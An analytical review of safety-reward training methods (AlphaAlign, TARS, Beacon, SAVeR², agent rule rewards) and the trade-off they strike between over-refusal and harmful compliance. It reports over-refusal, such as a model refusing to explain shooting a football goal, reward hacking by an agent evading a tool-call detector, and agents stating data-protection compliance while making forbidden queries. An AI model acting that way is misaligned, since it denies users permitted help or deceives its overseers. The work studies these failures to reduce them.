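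The balance between over-refusal and unsafe compliance depends partly on the mix of training prompts, which is separate from the rules. The researchers varied that mix only for models trained with the RBR. They trained Human-PPO on equal numbers of hard-refusal and safe prompts, and no public result shows how much less it would have refused with twice as many safe ones.

### Comparisons that OpenAI did not run

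The most useful missing comparison is preference training with AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI. Human-PPO and RBR-PPO differ both in who judges the answers and in how the judgements reach the chat model. People's comparisons were used to train a reward model, while the grader's judgements went straight into the reward. Mu and colleagues credit the direct route with preserving detail, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of changing the judge. To test this, they could also have trained an ordinary reward model on the 27,000 ranked synthetic answers they used to fit a couple of dozen weights. If a chat model trained with that reward model had refused as much as Human-PPO, the case for the direct route would be strong.

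Another possible baseline was a method that learns helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *RISA* (2026) summarises one such method, Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on helpfulness preferences and a cost model on separately collected harmlessness preferences, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Human-PPO's single reward model learned both from a dataset in which safety comparisons made up only 1%. That mixture may have caused some of its over-refusal, and a separate cost model would have shown how much.

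The researchers could also have tried a plain penalty for refusing safe requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses something close to this on harmless prompts, where the reward is the average of a learned helpfulness score and a language model's judgement of whether the answer is a refusal. OpenAI's grader was very good at recognising statements of inability, so adding a single rule against them on safe requests to the human-data reward model might have removed much of the over-refusal. The hand-set weights are the closest test of this, and their good F1 score suggests that the full set of propositions improves style more than it reduces over-refusal or unsafe compliance. OpenAI's later method, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), instead uses a more detailed reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and gives credit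 for indirect help.

Finally, OpenAI never tuned a human-data model along the whole trade-off between the two errors. Its rule-trained models cover a range of caution levels because they use different weights, prompt ratios and reward models. The three human-data models (the one that refused everything, the repaired version and the one with 518 answers) all refuse heavily. A few more runs with different proportions of safe prompts would have traced a curve to compare with the rule-trained models. The Medium model with the larger hand-set weights beats one point near the cautious end of that curve, but the rest of the curve is unknown.

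## AlphaAlign and TARS: simple safety rewards on small open models, 2025

OpenAI's rule score needed 21 graded propositions, fitted weights and a grader about the size of GPT-4. In 2025, two research groups tried much simpler rewards on open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. AlphaAlign checks the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". TARS scores answers to harmful prompts with an existing content filter and answers to safe prompts with an existing reward model. AlphaAlign made jailbreaks far less successful on all three of its main models, but over-refusal fell on two and rose on the third. TARS beat the other training methods in its comparison, though its tests suggest that the mix of prompts and reasoning before answering mattered more than the separate safety reward.

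### How AlphaAlign scores an answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, start with prompts that already have a label, harmful or safe. A template tells the model to reason about the safety of the request in one tagged section and to answer in another. If the model judges the request unsafe, it should answer with something like "Sorry, I can't comply". The reward then depends on the label:

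Harmful prompt: reward = format + refusal

Safe prompt: reward = format − refusal + helpfulness

The format term is a fixed amount for using both sections correctly, but no term scores the reasoning itself. The refusal term is another fixed amount, which applies if a program finds one of 20 listed phrases in the answer section.

The model writes eight answers to each prompt. For the helpfulness term, a reward model scores all eight answers to each safe prompt. AlphaAlign normalises these scores within the group, as GRPO does (although AlphaAlign trains with PPO), and replaces negative results with zero. Answers that contain a refusal phrase get zero regardless of their reward-model score.

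The example below uses one of the paper's sample prompts, a question about how to burn calories effectively. It has four answers instead of eight, all in the right format. The reward model scores are invented, and both fixed amounts are set to 1.

| Answer to the safe prompt | Reward model score | Normalised | Helpfulness term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed exercise plan | 5 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.34 |
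| Short list of exercises | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Vague advice | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| "Sorry, I can't comply" | −1 | −1.34 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off at zero keeps the vague answer's total above the refusal's 0. If the reward model had scored that answer lowest of the four, its normalised score would have been −1.34, and its total without the cut-off would have been −0.34. With the cut-off, a properly formatted attempt always gets a higher total than a properly formatted refusal, however overcautious the reward model is. OpenAI had to fit weights to get a similar result.

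For a harmful prompt, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, a refusal earns 1 + 1 = 2 and a set of instructions earns 1. A suggestion to ask the neighbour for the password also earns 1 because it contains no refusal phrase, so a harmless alternative scores no better than the harmful answer.

### What a list of phrases can miss

String matching is fast and free, and it always gives the same result for the same text. The template also makes refusals easier to detect by prescribing a standard one. But the list includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am not", and a match anywhere in the answer counts. A draft email that says "I'm sorry I missed the meeting" would count as a refusal. So would an answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear your internet is down" and then explains how to get into the neighbour's network, and it would earn the full 2 points on a harmful prompt.

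The opposite mistake is also possible. A lecture about healthy attitudes to weight that never discusses burning calories avoids the penalty because it contains no listed phrase. The reward model would probably rate it below average, but the cut-off would then give it the same total as the vague advice.

Under OpenAI's method, a language model would judge such answers by their content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only string matching and did not explore more sophisticated checks. Their sample refusals are short and plain, with no sign that the model had learned to apologise and then comply, but there are too few samples to rule this out.

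### AlphaAlign's results

The training set had 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and all of XSTest, so the researchers needed another test for over-refusal. They used CoCoNot's 379 requests that a model should answer. They tested three instruction-tuned models, meaning models that their developers had already trained as assistants, and compared AlphaAlign with three other methods:

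- Direct Refusal trains the model to imitate refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to safe ones.
- Circuit Breakers alters the model's internal representations so that harmful output breaks off.
- SCoT trains the model to imitate written reasoning about whether a request is safe.

In the table, "jailbreak" is the average success rate across four jailbreak tests, and "answered" is the share of the CoCoNot requests the model answered. All figures are percentages.

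| Training | Qwen2.5-3B jailbreak | Qwen2.5-3B answered | Llama3.2-3B jailbreak | Llama3.2-3B answered | Qwen2.5-7B jailbreak | Qwen2.5-7B answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.0 | 88.9 | 11.7 | 88.9 | 25.3 | 96.3 |
| Direct Refusal | 11.7 | 86.5 | 8.3 | 84.4 | 1.2 | 87.3 |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.4 | 87.3 | 3.5 | 93.1 | 0.9 | 98.9 |
| SCoT | 10.8 | 74.9 | 6.2 | 76.8 | 1.8 | 89.4 |
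| AlphaAlign | 3.9 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 91.3 | 0.2 | 93.1 |

Jailbreak success fell sharply on every model. AlphaAlign also nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, which were already rare. On the StrongREJECT test, they fell from 3.5%, 6.1% and 1.9% to 0.3%, 0.3% and 0%.

The changes in over-refusal are much smaller. Each 3B model went from 42 refusals to 33, while the 7B model went from 14 to 26. If we treat the scores as independent, the 2.4-point gain on each 3B model is slightly larger than its standard error, and the 3.2-point loss on the 7B model is about twice its standard error. The evidence that AlphaAlign made the larger model refuse more is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it made either of the smaller ones refuse less. One possible reason for the different results is that the 7B model had little over-refusal to remove.

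The researchers also checked the model every 10 updates during training and kept the best version. If they chose it by its scores on these same tests, the results somewhat overstate its performance.

Some of the improvement might have come from the template, which makes the model think about safety before it answers. According to a summary of the conference version of *AlphaAlign* on the website PaperNotes, adding the template to Qwen2.5-3B without any training raised its safety score on one jailbreak test from 58.7% to 68.4%. In the main results, 31.6% of attacks on the untrained Qwen2.5-3B assistant succeed on the same test, which is also a safety score of 68.4%. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the untrained model in the main results already had the template. If so, training alone reduced the attack success rate from 31.6% to 6.4%.

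### Did AlphaAlign break the trade-off?

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as "breaking the safety-utility trade-off", where utility means general usefulness, including a willingness to answer safe requests. The version accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR, also titled *AlphaAlign*, still contains the phrase.

Only the smallest Qwen model clearly fits that description. It became safer, answered more safe requests, gained 4.4 points on school mathematics problems and lost 0.1 on MMLU. The Llama model lost 8.3 points on the mathematics test and 2.1 on MMLU. The 7B Qwen model improved at mathematics, but its refusals of safe requests nearly doubled. All three followed instructions better than their untrained versions, according to an automatic comparison.

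The results for Circuit Breakers weaken the claim. Llama answered 93.1% of the safe requests with Circuit Breakers, compared with 91.3% with AlphaAlign, and the 7B Qwen answered 98.9%, compared with 93.1%. However, Circuit Breakers had a higher average jailbreak rate than AlphaAlign on all three models, and on the 7B model it raised the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT's direct requests from 1.9% to 5.8%. A developer who cared mainly about over-refusal could reasonably prefer Circuit Breakers for two of the three models.

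AlphaAlign beat Direct Refusal and SCoT on both errors with every model, which is good evidence of a better trade-off. But those two methods and Circuit Breakers don't use reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the phrase-based reward or whether any sensible reward, applied to the model's own answers, would have done as well.

The researchers also trained a model without the helpfulness term. They report, in graphs, that its general ability suffered, and they conclude that the term preserves usefulness without compromising safety. PaperNotes calls this model a "harmfulness classifier", meaning that it sorts requests correctly but answers the safe ones badly. The comparison covered jailbreaks and general ability but not CoCoNot, so we don't know how the helpfulness term affects refusals.

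The AlphaAlign-Zero run started from the base Qwen2.5-3B model and used only the format and refusal terms. Its over-refusal rate kept falling during training. This suggests that the penalty for refusal phrases can reduce over-refusal by itself, and that the helpfulness term is needed to make the resulting answers useful. OpenAI's run without a reward model score on safety prompts suggested the same.

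### How TARS uses two rewards

TARS stands for Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 3,600 examples of another model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoning about harmful prompts. They kept this stage short so that the model's answers would stay varied. They then used GRPO with a different reward for each kind of prompt:

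Harmful prompt: reward = format × safety score

Safe prompt: reward = format × helpfulness score

The format score is 1 if the model correctly marks the start and end of its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. For the safety score, OpenAI's moderation filter rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several categories of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, the safety score is 1. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the highest rating, so a rating of 0.6 gives 0.4. For the helpfulness score, a reward model rates the answer and a formula converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. A rating of 2 becomes 0.88, and a rating of −1 becomes 0.27.

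TARS is a rule-based reward only in a loose sense, since everything except its format check relies on two trained networks. It also has no rule about refusing. On a harmful prompt, a useful safe alternative scores as well as a refusal, which AlphaAlign's reward doesn't allow. Nonsense can score as well too. Kim and colleagues mention that a model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could earn a full score by saying that cocktails are sweet. On a safe prompt, a refusal scores lower than an answer only if the reward model rates it lower. TARS therefore has no way to correct for a reward model as cautious as OpenAI's first one.

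In an early run, the researchers trained the model only on harmful prompts. The reward soon stopped rising, the model's reasoning got shorter, and it began refusing harmless questions. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might encourage injury and refused.

They therefore mixed in safe prompts. Each run used 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Half of the safe prompts were ordinary instructions, and half came from the easier part of OR-Bench, whose safe prompts look harmful. Some of the harmful prompts were attacks that an automated search had found to work on the model before reinforcement learning.

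### What TARS was compared with, and how it did

The comparisons are stronger than AlphaAlign's in one important way. Kim and colleagues trained three alternatives on the same prompts at all five proportions, with roughly equal computing power:

- imitation of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers
- preference training on pairs of answers ranked by the TARS reward
- reinforcement learning with the same reward but no reasoning

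Varying the share of harmful prompts gives a curve for each method instead of a single point. OpenAI's experiment had no such curve for human data. As the share rose, TARS became safer and refused more. Across the range, it had the best combination of resistance to attack and willingness to answer XSTest's safe questions. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came closer to TARS than imitation with reasoning did. The results of imitation and preference training barely changed as the share changed.

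The curves appear only as graphs, but the researchers give some rates for the models trained on equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. They tested these with two automated attack methods, PAIR and GCG. Among answers in which the model finished its reasoning properly, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | TARS | Imitation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5.6% | 27.0% |
| GCG | 7.2% | 17.3% |

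Under GCG attacks, TARS failed to finish its reasoning properly in nearly a third of its answers, and those answers were less safe. Across all answers, GCG succeeded about 10% of the time against TARS and 18% against the model trained by imitation.

Apparently, little of this comes from having a separate safety reward. In another run, the researchers used the general reward model on harmful prompts too, and the resulting models had nearly the same trade-off, though they covered a narrower range of caution. The separate safety score made it easier to train a very cautious model, but at a given level of safety it reduced refusals little or not at all. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals without loss of safety, and so did reasoning. As in OpenAI's smaller experiments, the choice of training prompts had a large effect of its own.

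TARS also did slightly better than a Llama model more than five times its size, with 8 billion parameters and Circuit Breakers. The published Circuit Breakers models had trained on XSTest, so Kim and colleagues retrained them without it before testing. The Llama version then refused a little more, while a Mistral version refused far more because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

Two of the TARS researchers returned to the method in 2026. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* tests compliance on XSTest and on two newer sets of safe prompts that look harmful, Fortress and FalseReject, and concludes that TARS-style training only partly reduces over-refusal. On a combined measure of safety and compliance, a newly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model using the TARS approach scored 0.892, a 7-billion-parameter TARS model 0.909, and the researchers' new method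 0.930.

These scores make the results look closer to perfect than they are, because the paper combines the two rates with a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of their squares), which gives more weight to the higher rate. A model that refused everything would score about 0.71 but have an F1 of 0. A score of 0.89 could mean that both rates are 89%, or that the model resists 99% of attacks and refuses 22% of safe requests.

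### How the two papers judge refusal and harm

| | AlphaAlign | TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on harmful prompts | Phrase list | OpenAI's moderation filter |
| Reward on safe prompts | Phrase list and reward model | Reward model |
| Test of harm | Phrase list, then Llama Guard | Classifier from the HarmBench test |
| Test of refusal | CoCoNot, with no separate judge named | XSTest, with the StrongReject evaluator |

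AlphaAlign's test reuses the phrase check from its training. An answer that contains a listed phrase counts as a failed attack, and only the remaining answers go to Llama Guard. If the model had learned to apologise and then comply, it would have earned the full reward in training and a perfect safety score in the test. Running Llama Guard on every answer would easily show whether this happened. TARS used neither of its test judges in training, so its safety figures are more trustworthy, even though its attack rates are higher.

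The phrase list's effect on the over-refusal comparison is harder to judge. Röttger and colleagues found fewer Llama 2 refusals by matching phrases than by sorting responses by hand. If Zhang and colleagues also used their list on CoCoNot, it would catch nearly all of AlphaAlign's refusals, because they follow the template. It might miss some refusals from models that word theirs differently. Gibberish would also count as an answer under the list, whereas the StrongReject evaluator evidently counted the Mistral model's gibberish as refusal. Circuit Breakers' 98.9% on CoCoNot could therefore be too high.

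The attack rates in the two papers aren't comparable either, since the researchers used different models and different harmful requests. XSTest would be the obvious shared test of over-refusal, but AlphaAlign's models trained on it.

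## Safety rewards for reasoning models, 2026

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward can score both the reasoning and the answer. AlphaAlign and TARS trained models to reason, but their rewards scored only the answer and the format. Two methods from late 2026, Beacon and SAVeR², score the reasoning too. Models trained with Beacon gave few harmful answers and showed almost no over-refusal on XSTest, but Beacon's reward comes from a learned model and explains only part of the gain. SAVeR² uses written criteria. Adding safe prompts to its training and rewarding the model for answering them cut over-refusal from 48% to 22% but raised the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 4%.

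### Why score the reasoning?

A model asked for a phishing email might draft the email in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. A reward that scores only the answer would give this response full marks, although the user may be able to read the draft. A model can also conclude in its reasoning that a request is harmless and then refuse it anyway. Scoring both parts lets developers penalise either mismatch. But it also gives the grader much more text to judge, and the model may learn to write safety analysis that the grader rewards without getting better at deciding when to refuse.

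### When all the answers score alike

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, show how often this happens in safety training. In a preliminary test with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. If each answer to a harmful prompt has a probability p of being safe, then:

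Probability of a mixed group = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

When the model has a 50% chance of answering a prompt safely, 99% of groups contain both safe and unsafe answers. That share falls to 57% when the chance is 10%, and to 8% when it is 1%. The model therefore learns least from prompts it rarely answers safely.

Chen and colleagues' version of GRPO also has an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the model's output. When all the scores are equal, the bonus still spreads probability across different unsafe answers. With their weights, two unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would drift towards 67% and 33%. Developers can avoid this second problem by leaving the bonus out.

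When all eight answers in a group are unsafe, graded scores usually avoid the ties that would give GRPO no learning signal. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small differences. It can then reinforce a slightly less harmful answer as strongly as it would reinforce a proper refusal in a group containing both refusals and unsafe answers.

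### What Beacon changes

Chen and colleagues call their modified method Beacon. It makes four changes:

- **Filtering:** The method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It drops the pair with the smallest difference, so the model learns from six of the eight answers.
- **Reference answers:** For each harmful prompt, the model also learns to imitate a safe answer, which helps even when all its own answers are unsafe.
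- **Separate rewards:** Harmful and safe prompts have different reward formulas.
- **An anchor:** On safe prompts, an extra penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

The scores come from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that rates the reasoning and the answer for safety, usefulness and honesty:

Harmful prompt: reward = format × safety

Safe prompt: reward = format × the lower of (safety) and (average of safety, usefulness and honesty)

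As in TARS, the format term is either 1 or 0. Suppose a refusal of a safe request scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.5 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The refusal would score higher on safety alone, but the safe-prompt formula gives it 0.5 and the helpful answer 0.8.

This reward, like TARS's, is only loosely rule-based. The format check and the choice of formula are explicit rules, but no grader compares the text with written criteria, and only ArmoRM's scores can penalize a needless refusal.

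### The DeepSeek-8B result

The most striking result was for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. Plain GRPO gave it a "safety error" of 16.1% and an over-refusal rate of 25.6% on XSTest, while Beacon gave it 6.3% and 0.4%. The two improvements are not independent, because the safety error is the average of three harmful-answer rates and the XSTest over-refusal rate.

ThinkSafe and STAR-1 train a model to imitate safe reasoning, without reinforcement learning. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

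| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average harm | XSTest refusals | Safety error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.3 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 39.1 |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 26.5 | 21.2 | 24.9 | 1.6 | 19.1 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 18.8 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 | 16.1 |
| Beacon | 20.9 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 6.3 |

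Nearly two-thirds of Beacon's lead over plain GRPO in safety error comes from XSTest. Average harm still fell usefully, from 13.0% to 8.2%, although plain GRPO did slightly better on HarmBench.

The model trained with plain GRPO refused 64 of XSTest's 250 safe questions (25.6%), while the model trained with Beacon refused one (0.4%), as did the untreated model. Beacon therefore avoided the over-refusal that plain GRPO introduced. Because the untreated model refused only one safe question, these results can't show whether Beacon reduces existing over-refusal.

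Such severe over-refusal was also unusual. After training with plain GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 6.4% of the safe questions, Qwen3-8B refused 2.0%, and Qwen3-4B refused 0.8%, or two questions. Qwen3-4B refused three after training with Beacon.

### Reward, optimiser or data?

The best evidence on what caused the gain comes from Qwen3-8B, where Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method. These are the XSTest over-refusal rates for versions that all kept the filtering and reference answers:

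| | No anchor on safe prompts | Anchor on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without separate rewards | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| With separate rewards | 6.6% | 1.2% |

Used alone, the reward and the anchor each removed roughly half of the over-refusal. With only one of them, the model still refused more than five times as often as it did with both.

The reduction in harmful answers seems to come more from the data and filtering than from the separate rewards. The safety error rose from 1.9% to 4.7% without reference answers and to 5.4% without filtering, but only to 2.0% without the separate rewards. These figures need some caution, because one row of the table can't be right if the column means what it does elsewhere. That row lists a safety error of 2.4% and an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, which alone would add 3.6 points to a four-test average.

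Another odd result is that the version with filtering alone refused 10.2% of safe questions, while plain GRPO on the same model refused 2.0%. Chen and colleagues do not state which reward the plain GRPO model received, so the two versions may have differed in more than the filter. They also report no such breakdown for the DeepSeek-8B model, where over-refusal was much worse.

The reference answers come from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*. They had each model write its own training answers, adding an instruction to refuse when the prompt was harmful, and kept those that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 accepted. Imitating such answers alone cut Qwen3-8B's safety error from 19.6% to 4.5%, compared with 1.9% for Beacon and 15.5% for plain GRPO. Imitation therefore accounts for most of Beacon's improvement over the untreated model on Qwen3-8B. On DeepSeek-8B, imitation left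 average harm at 24.9%, so Beacon's reinforcement learning added much more there.

Llama Guard 3 also judged the harm tests, so Beacon learned to imitate answers that the same judge had already approved. This doesn't seem to have distorted the main comparison. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-6 and human annotators judge the Qwen3-8B models. Across the three sets of judgements, Beacon's safety error ranged from 1.9% to 2.1% and plain GRPO's from 15.5% to 16.8%. A bigger weakness is that over-refusal was measured only with XSTest.

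### SAVeR²'s four graded rewards

SAVeR² is much closer to OpenAI's rule-based rewards, because a language model grades each output against written criteria. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used GPT-4o as the grader and trained DeepSeek models of several sizes with GRPO. For each harmful prompt the reward has four parts, each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally:

| Reward | What the grader looks for | Guideline written for each prompt |
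|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning | The reasoning identifies the risks without exploring harmful details | The risks that a good analysis should cover |
| Non-maliciousness | The output contains nothing harmful | Harmful content related to the prompt |
| Consistency | The answer follows from the reasoning | None |
| Usefulness | The answer gives constructive, safe advice | Safe advice related to the prompt |

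A model that drafts a phishing email in its reasoning and then refuses would lose marks for that reasoning. A bare refusal would lose marks for usefulness, but a refusal that also explained how to recognise phishing could get full marks. AlphaAlign gave no credit for such safe alternatives.

A second language model writes the guidelines before training, so the grader does not have to work out the risks of each request from scratch. Sun and colleagues compared the grader's scores with human ones and found that guidelines reduced GPT-4o's average error from 0.158 to 0.101. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's error fell from 0.279 to 0.201, which is still higher than GPT-4o's without guidelines.

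Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates 100 examples of safety reasoning. Training then mixes safety prompts with mathematics, coding and other tasks. When the safety update would make the model worse at those tasks, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. This step protects general ability, but its ablation does not measure over-refusal.

### Rewards for answering safe prompts

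To limit over-refusal, Sun and colleagues added safe prompts from FalseReject, with three rewards that mirror those for harmful prompts. The first is for reasoning that concludes the request is harmless and proceeds to the task, the second is for an answer consistent with that conclusion, and the third is for a correct and helpful answer.

The printed grading instructions for over-refusal award 0.2 points for each of five things: recognising the user's good intentions, separating safe parts of the request from risky ones, offering a safe solution, explaining the risks, and containing nothing harmful. These criteria suit requests that mix safe and risky parts. But a direct answer to a completely safe question might miss the points for discussing risks, while a polite refusal with an explanation and an alternative could earn most of the total points. The reward may therefore discourage over-refusal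 less than its name implies.

### What SAVeR² gained

Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the safe prompts and their rewards, and compared it with four existing methods that train models on examples of safe reasoning. In the table, harm is the average rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the other columns show refusals of safe prompts. OKTest is another set of harmless requests.

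| Model | Harm | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.3% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% |
| SafeChain | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2.0% |
| R1-Act | 21.2% | 39% | 35% | 73% | 49.0% |
| STAR-1 | 5.7% | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 3.0% | 61% | 44% | 89% | 64.7% |
| SAVeR² without safe prompts | 1.0% | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% |
| SAVeR² with safe prompts | 4.0% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% |

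Adding the safe prompts cut over-refusal by 25 percentage points and increased harm by 3 points. For most uses, that would be a good trade-off. The final model does better than STAR-1 on both measures, but it still refuses almost five times as often as the untreated model. On FalseReject, the source of its safe training prompts, it refuses about two in five prompts.

The main safety results evidently describe the more cautious version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues' headline scores on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are identical to those of SAVeR² without safe prompts, which refused nearly half of the safe requests. The headline safety scores and the 22.3% over-refusal rate therefore belong to different versions of the model.

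For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a plain GRPO model with a single safe-or-unsafe reward. It gave harmful answers to 0.8% of WildJailbreak prompts and about 6.8% of StrongREJECT prompts, counting direct requests and two kinds of attack. The main SAVeR² model did so for 1.6% and 0.4%. The two models differed more on a test of whether their reasoning recognises the real risks. SAVeR² scored 77.9% and plain GRPO 27.3%, though only SAVeR² was trained with a reward for that skill.

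Removing any one of three rewards increased the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak. It rose from 1.6% to 33.6% without the non-maliciousness reward, to 10.4% without the safety-reasoning reward, and to 6.8% without the consistency reward. There is no corresponding result for the usefulness reward, and no over-refusal rate is reported for any of these tests.

### How fair were SAVeR²'s comparisons?

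The four methods in the over-refusal table used their own training data, and Sun and colleagues do not report giving them the FalseReject prompts. The ablation is fairer, but it removes the safe prompts and their rewards together, so it does not rule out that a much simpler reward for answering the same prompts would have worked as well. Plain GRPO with those prompts would have been the most informative comparison, but the over-refusal table has no results for plain GRPO, AlphaAlign or TARS.

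Results for existing methods can also vary widely between papers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of StrongREJECT's direct requests and refused 30% of XSTest's safe questions. Lee and colleagues report 47.9% harmful answers and 2.4% refusals for a STAR-1 model of the same size and family. They applied every method by training only a small set of added weights, which probably left their STAR-1 model much closer to the model before safety training. Chen and colleagues' figures for STAR-1 and the other imitation methods are the same as Lee and colleagues', so Beacon's lead over them may partly reflect weak baselines.

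The judging was more independent because GPT-4o did the grading in training, while Llama Guard judged whether answers were harmful. Human annotators agreed with Llama Guard on 89% of a sample from the untreated model and 99% of one from SAVeR², although they found no unsafe answers in the second sample. Sun and colleagues don't name the model that judged refusals, so it could have been GPT-4o.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader. Its average harm was 2.5%, versus 1.3% with GPT-4o as the grader. This suggests that a small grader with guidelines is good enough for reducing harm, but they give no over-refusal rate for that model, and small graders did worse on over-refusal in OpenAI's experiment.

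### Written rules without a reward

*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it uses written rules but no rule-based reward. It puts the rules in a prompt and has the model reason about them while answering training questions. A classifier discards refusals of safe requests and answers to harmful ones, and the model then learns to imitate the remaining responses. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward would instead score the model's attempts against the rules and use those scores to guide later attempts.

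The prompt has five safety rules, on topics such as privacy and illegal activity, and five general rules about giving informative, helpful and balanced answers. Without the general rules, average over-refusal on OKTest and XSTest rose from 11.6% to 15.9% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 14.1% to 18.7% for Qwen3-14B. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by only 0.6 points for the DeepSeek model and by less than 0.1 points for Qwen3-14B.

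Each increase is only about twice its standard error, and Wu and colleagues report one result per setting, but the increase appears in both models. The classifier already discarded refusals of safe requests in both versions, so the general rules seem to have helped by changing how the model reasoned in the remaining examples.

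## Rule rewards for agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can take actions, for example by calling tools that search records, send email or delete files. Two teams, in 2025 and 2026, trained agents with rewards built from explicit rules, and their models became much less likely to carry out harmful requests. Neither team reported how often the trained models refused safe requests. Both instead measured how well the models called tools. That score fell by a few points for most models, by 28 points for one, and to zero for another.

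### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

An agent's tool calls can contradict what it says. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe a model that said it had to follow data protection protocols while making forbidden queries to a clinical database. They found 219 such cases across six leading models, even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised.

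*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Command-R had the lowest rate, partly because it seldom called tools at all. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. On benign requests, it called tools 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

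A reward based only on the agent's text would give full marks for a polite refusal even if it followed a harmful tool call. If the reward only penalised harmful calls, it would favour a model that had stopped using tools.

Over-refusal is also harder to recognise, because an agent can fail a safe task for many reasons. In *SafeClawBench* (2026), seven models succeeded in only 44.8% of their attempts at ordinary tasks, but wrongly refused in just 0.2%.

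### The 2025 rule reward

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, sorted requests into three types, each with its own condition for earning the reward:

- **Benign:** the agent makes a correctly formatted tool call without asking for confirmation.
- **Malicious:** the agent refuses and calls no tool.
- **Sensitive:** the agent asks the user to confirm, then calls the tool only if the user agrees.

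Sensitive requests are legitimate but risky, such as an administrator's request to delete temporary files. When the agent asked for confirmation during training, a simulated user answered "yes" or "no" at random. The agent also had to ask for confirmation when a tool returned malicious instructions.

The researchers added the refusal condition after an earlier version failed. At first they penalised only tool calls on malicious requests, and the model learned to attempt calls without the tag that the program used to detect them. They then trained a classifier to check that the answer was a refusal.

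These are the results for two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, before and after training on both malicious requests and malicious tools. Higher is better throughout.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test, malicious requests | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| Own test, sensitive requests | 0 | 97.3 | 0 | 86.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
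| Own test, useful tasks | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |
| BFCL | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |

The near-perfect safety scores come from the researchers' own tests, which use the same categories as the training data and have prompts written by the same language model, DeepSeek. The improvement is much smaller on Agent-SafetyBench, which other researchers built. Asking for confirmation also counts as a success there, so a model that asked before every action would get a perfect score.

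The 14B model's score fell 28 points on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls the right function with the right details, and 33 points on BFCL-Live. These drops are hard to reconcile with Sha and colleagues' conclusion that general performance doesn't fall significantly. Needless refusals or requests for confirmation could explain some of the decline. The model could also have become worse at choosing the right tool, because the reward for benign tasks checked only that a call had the right format.

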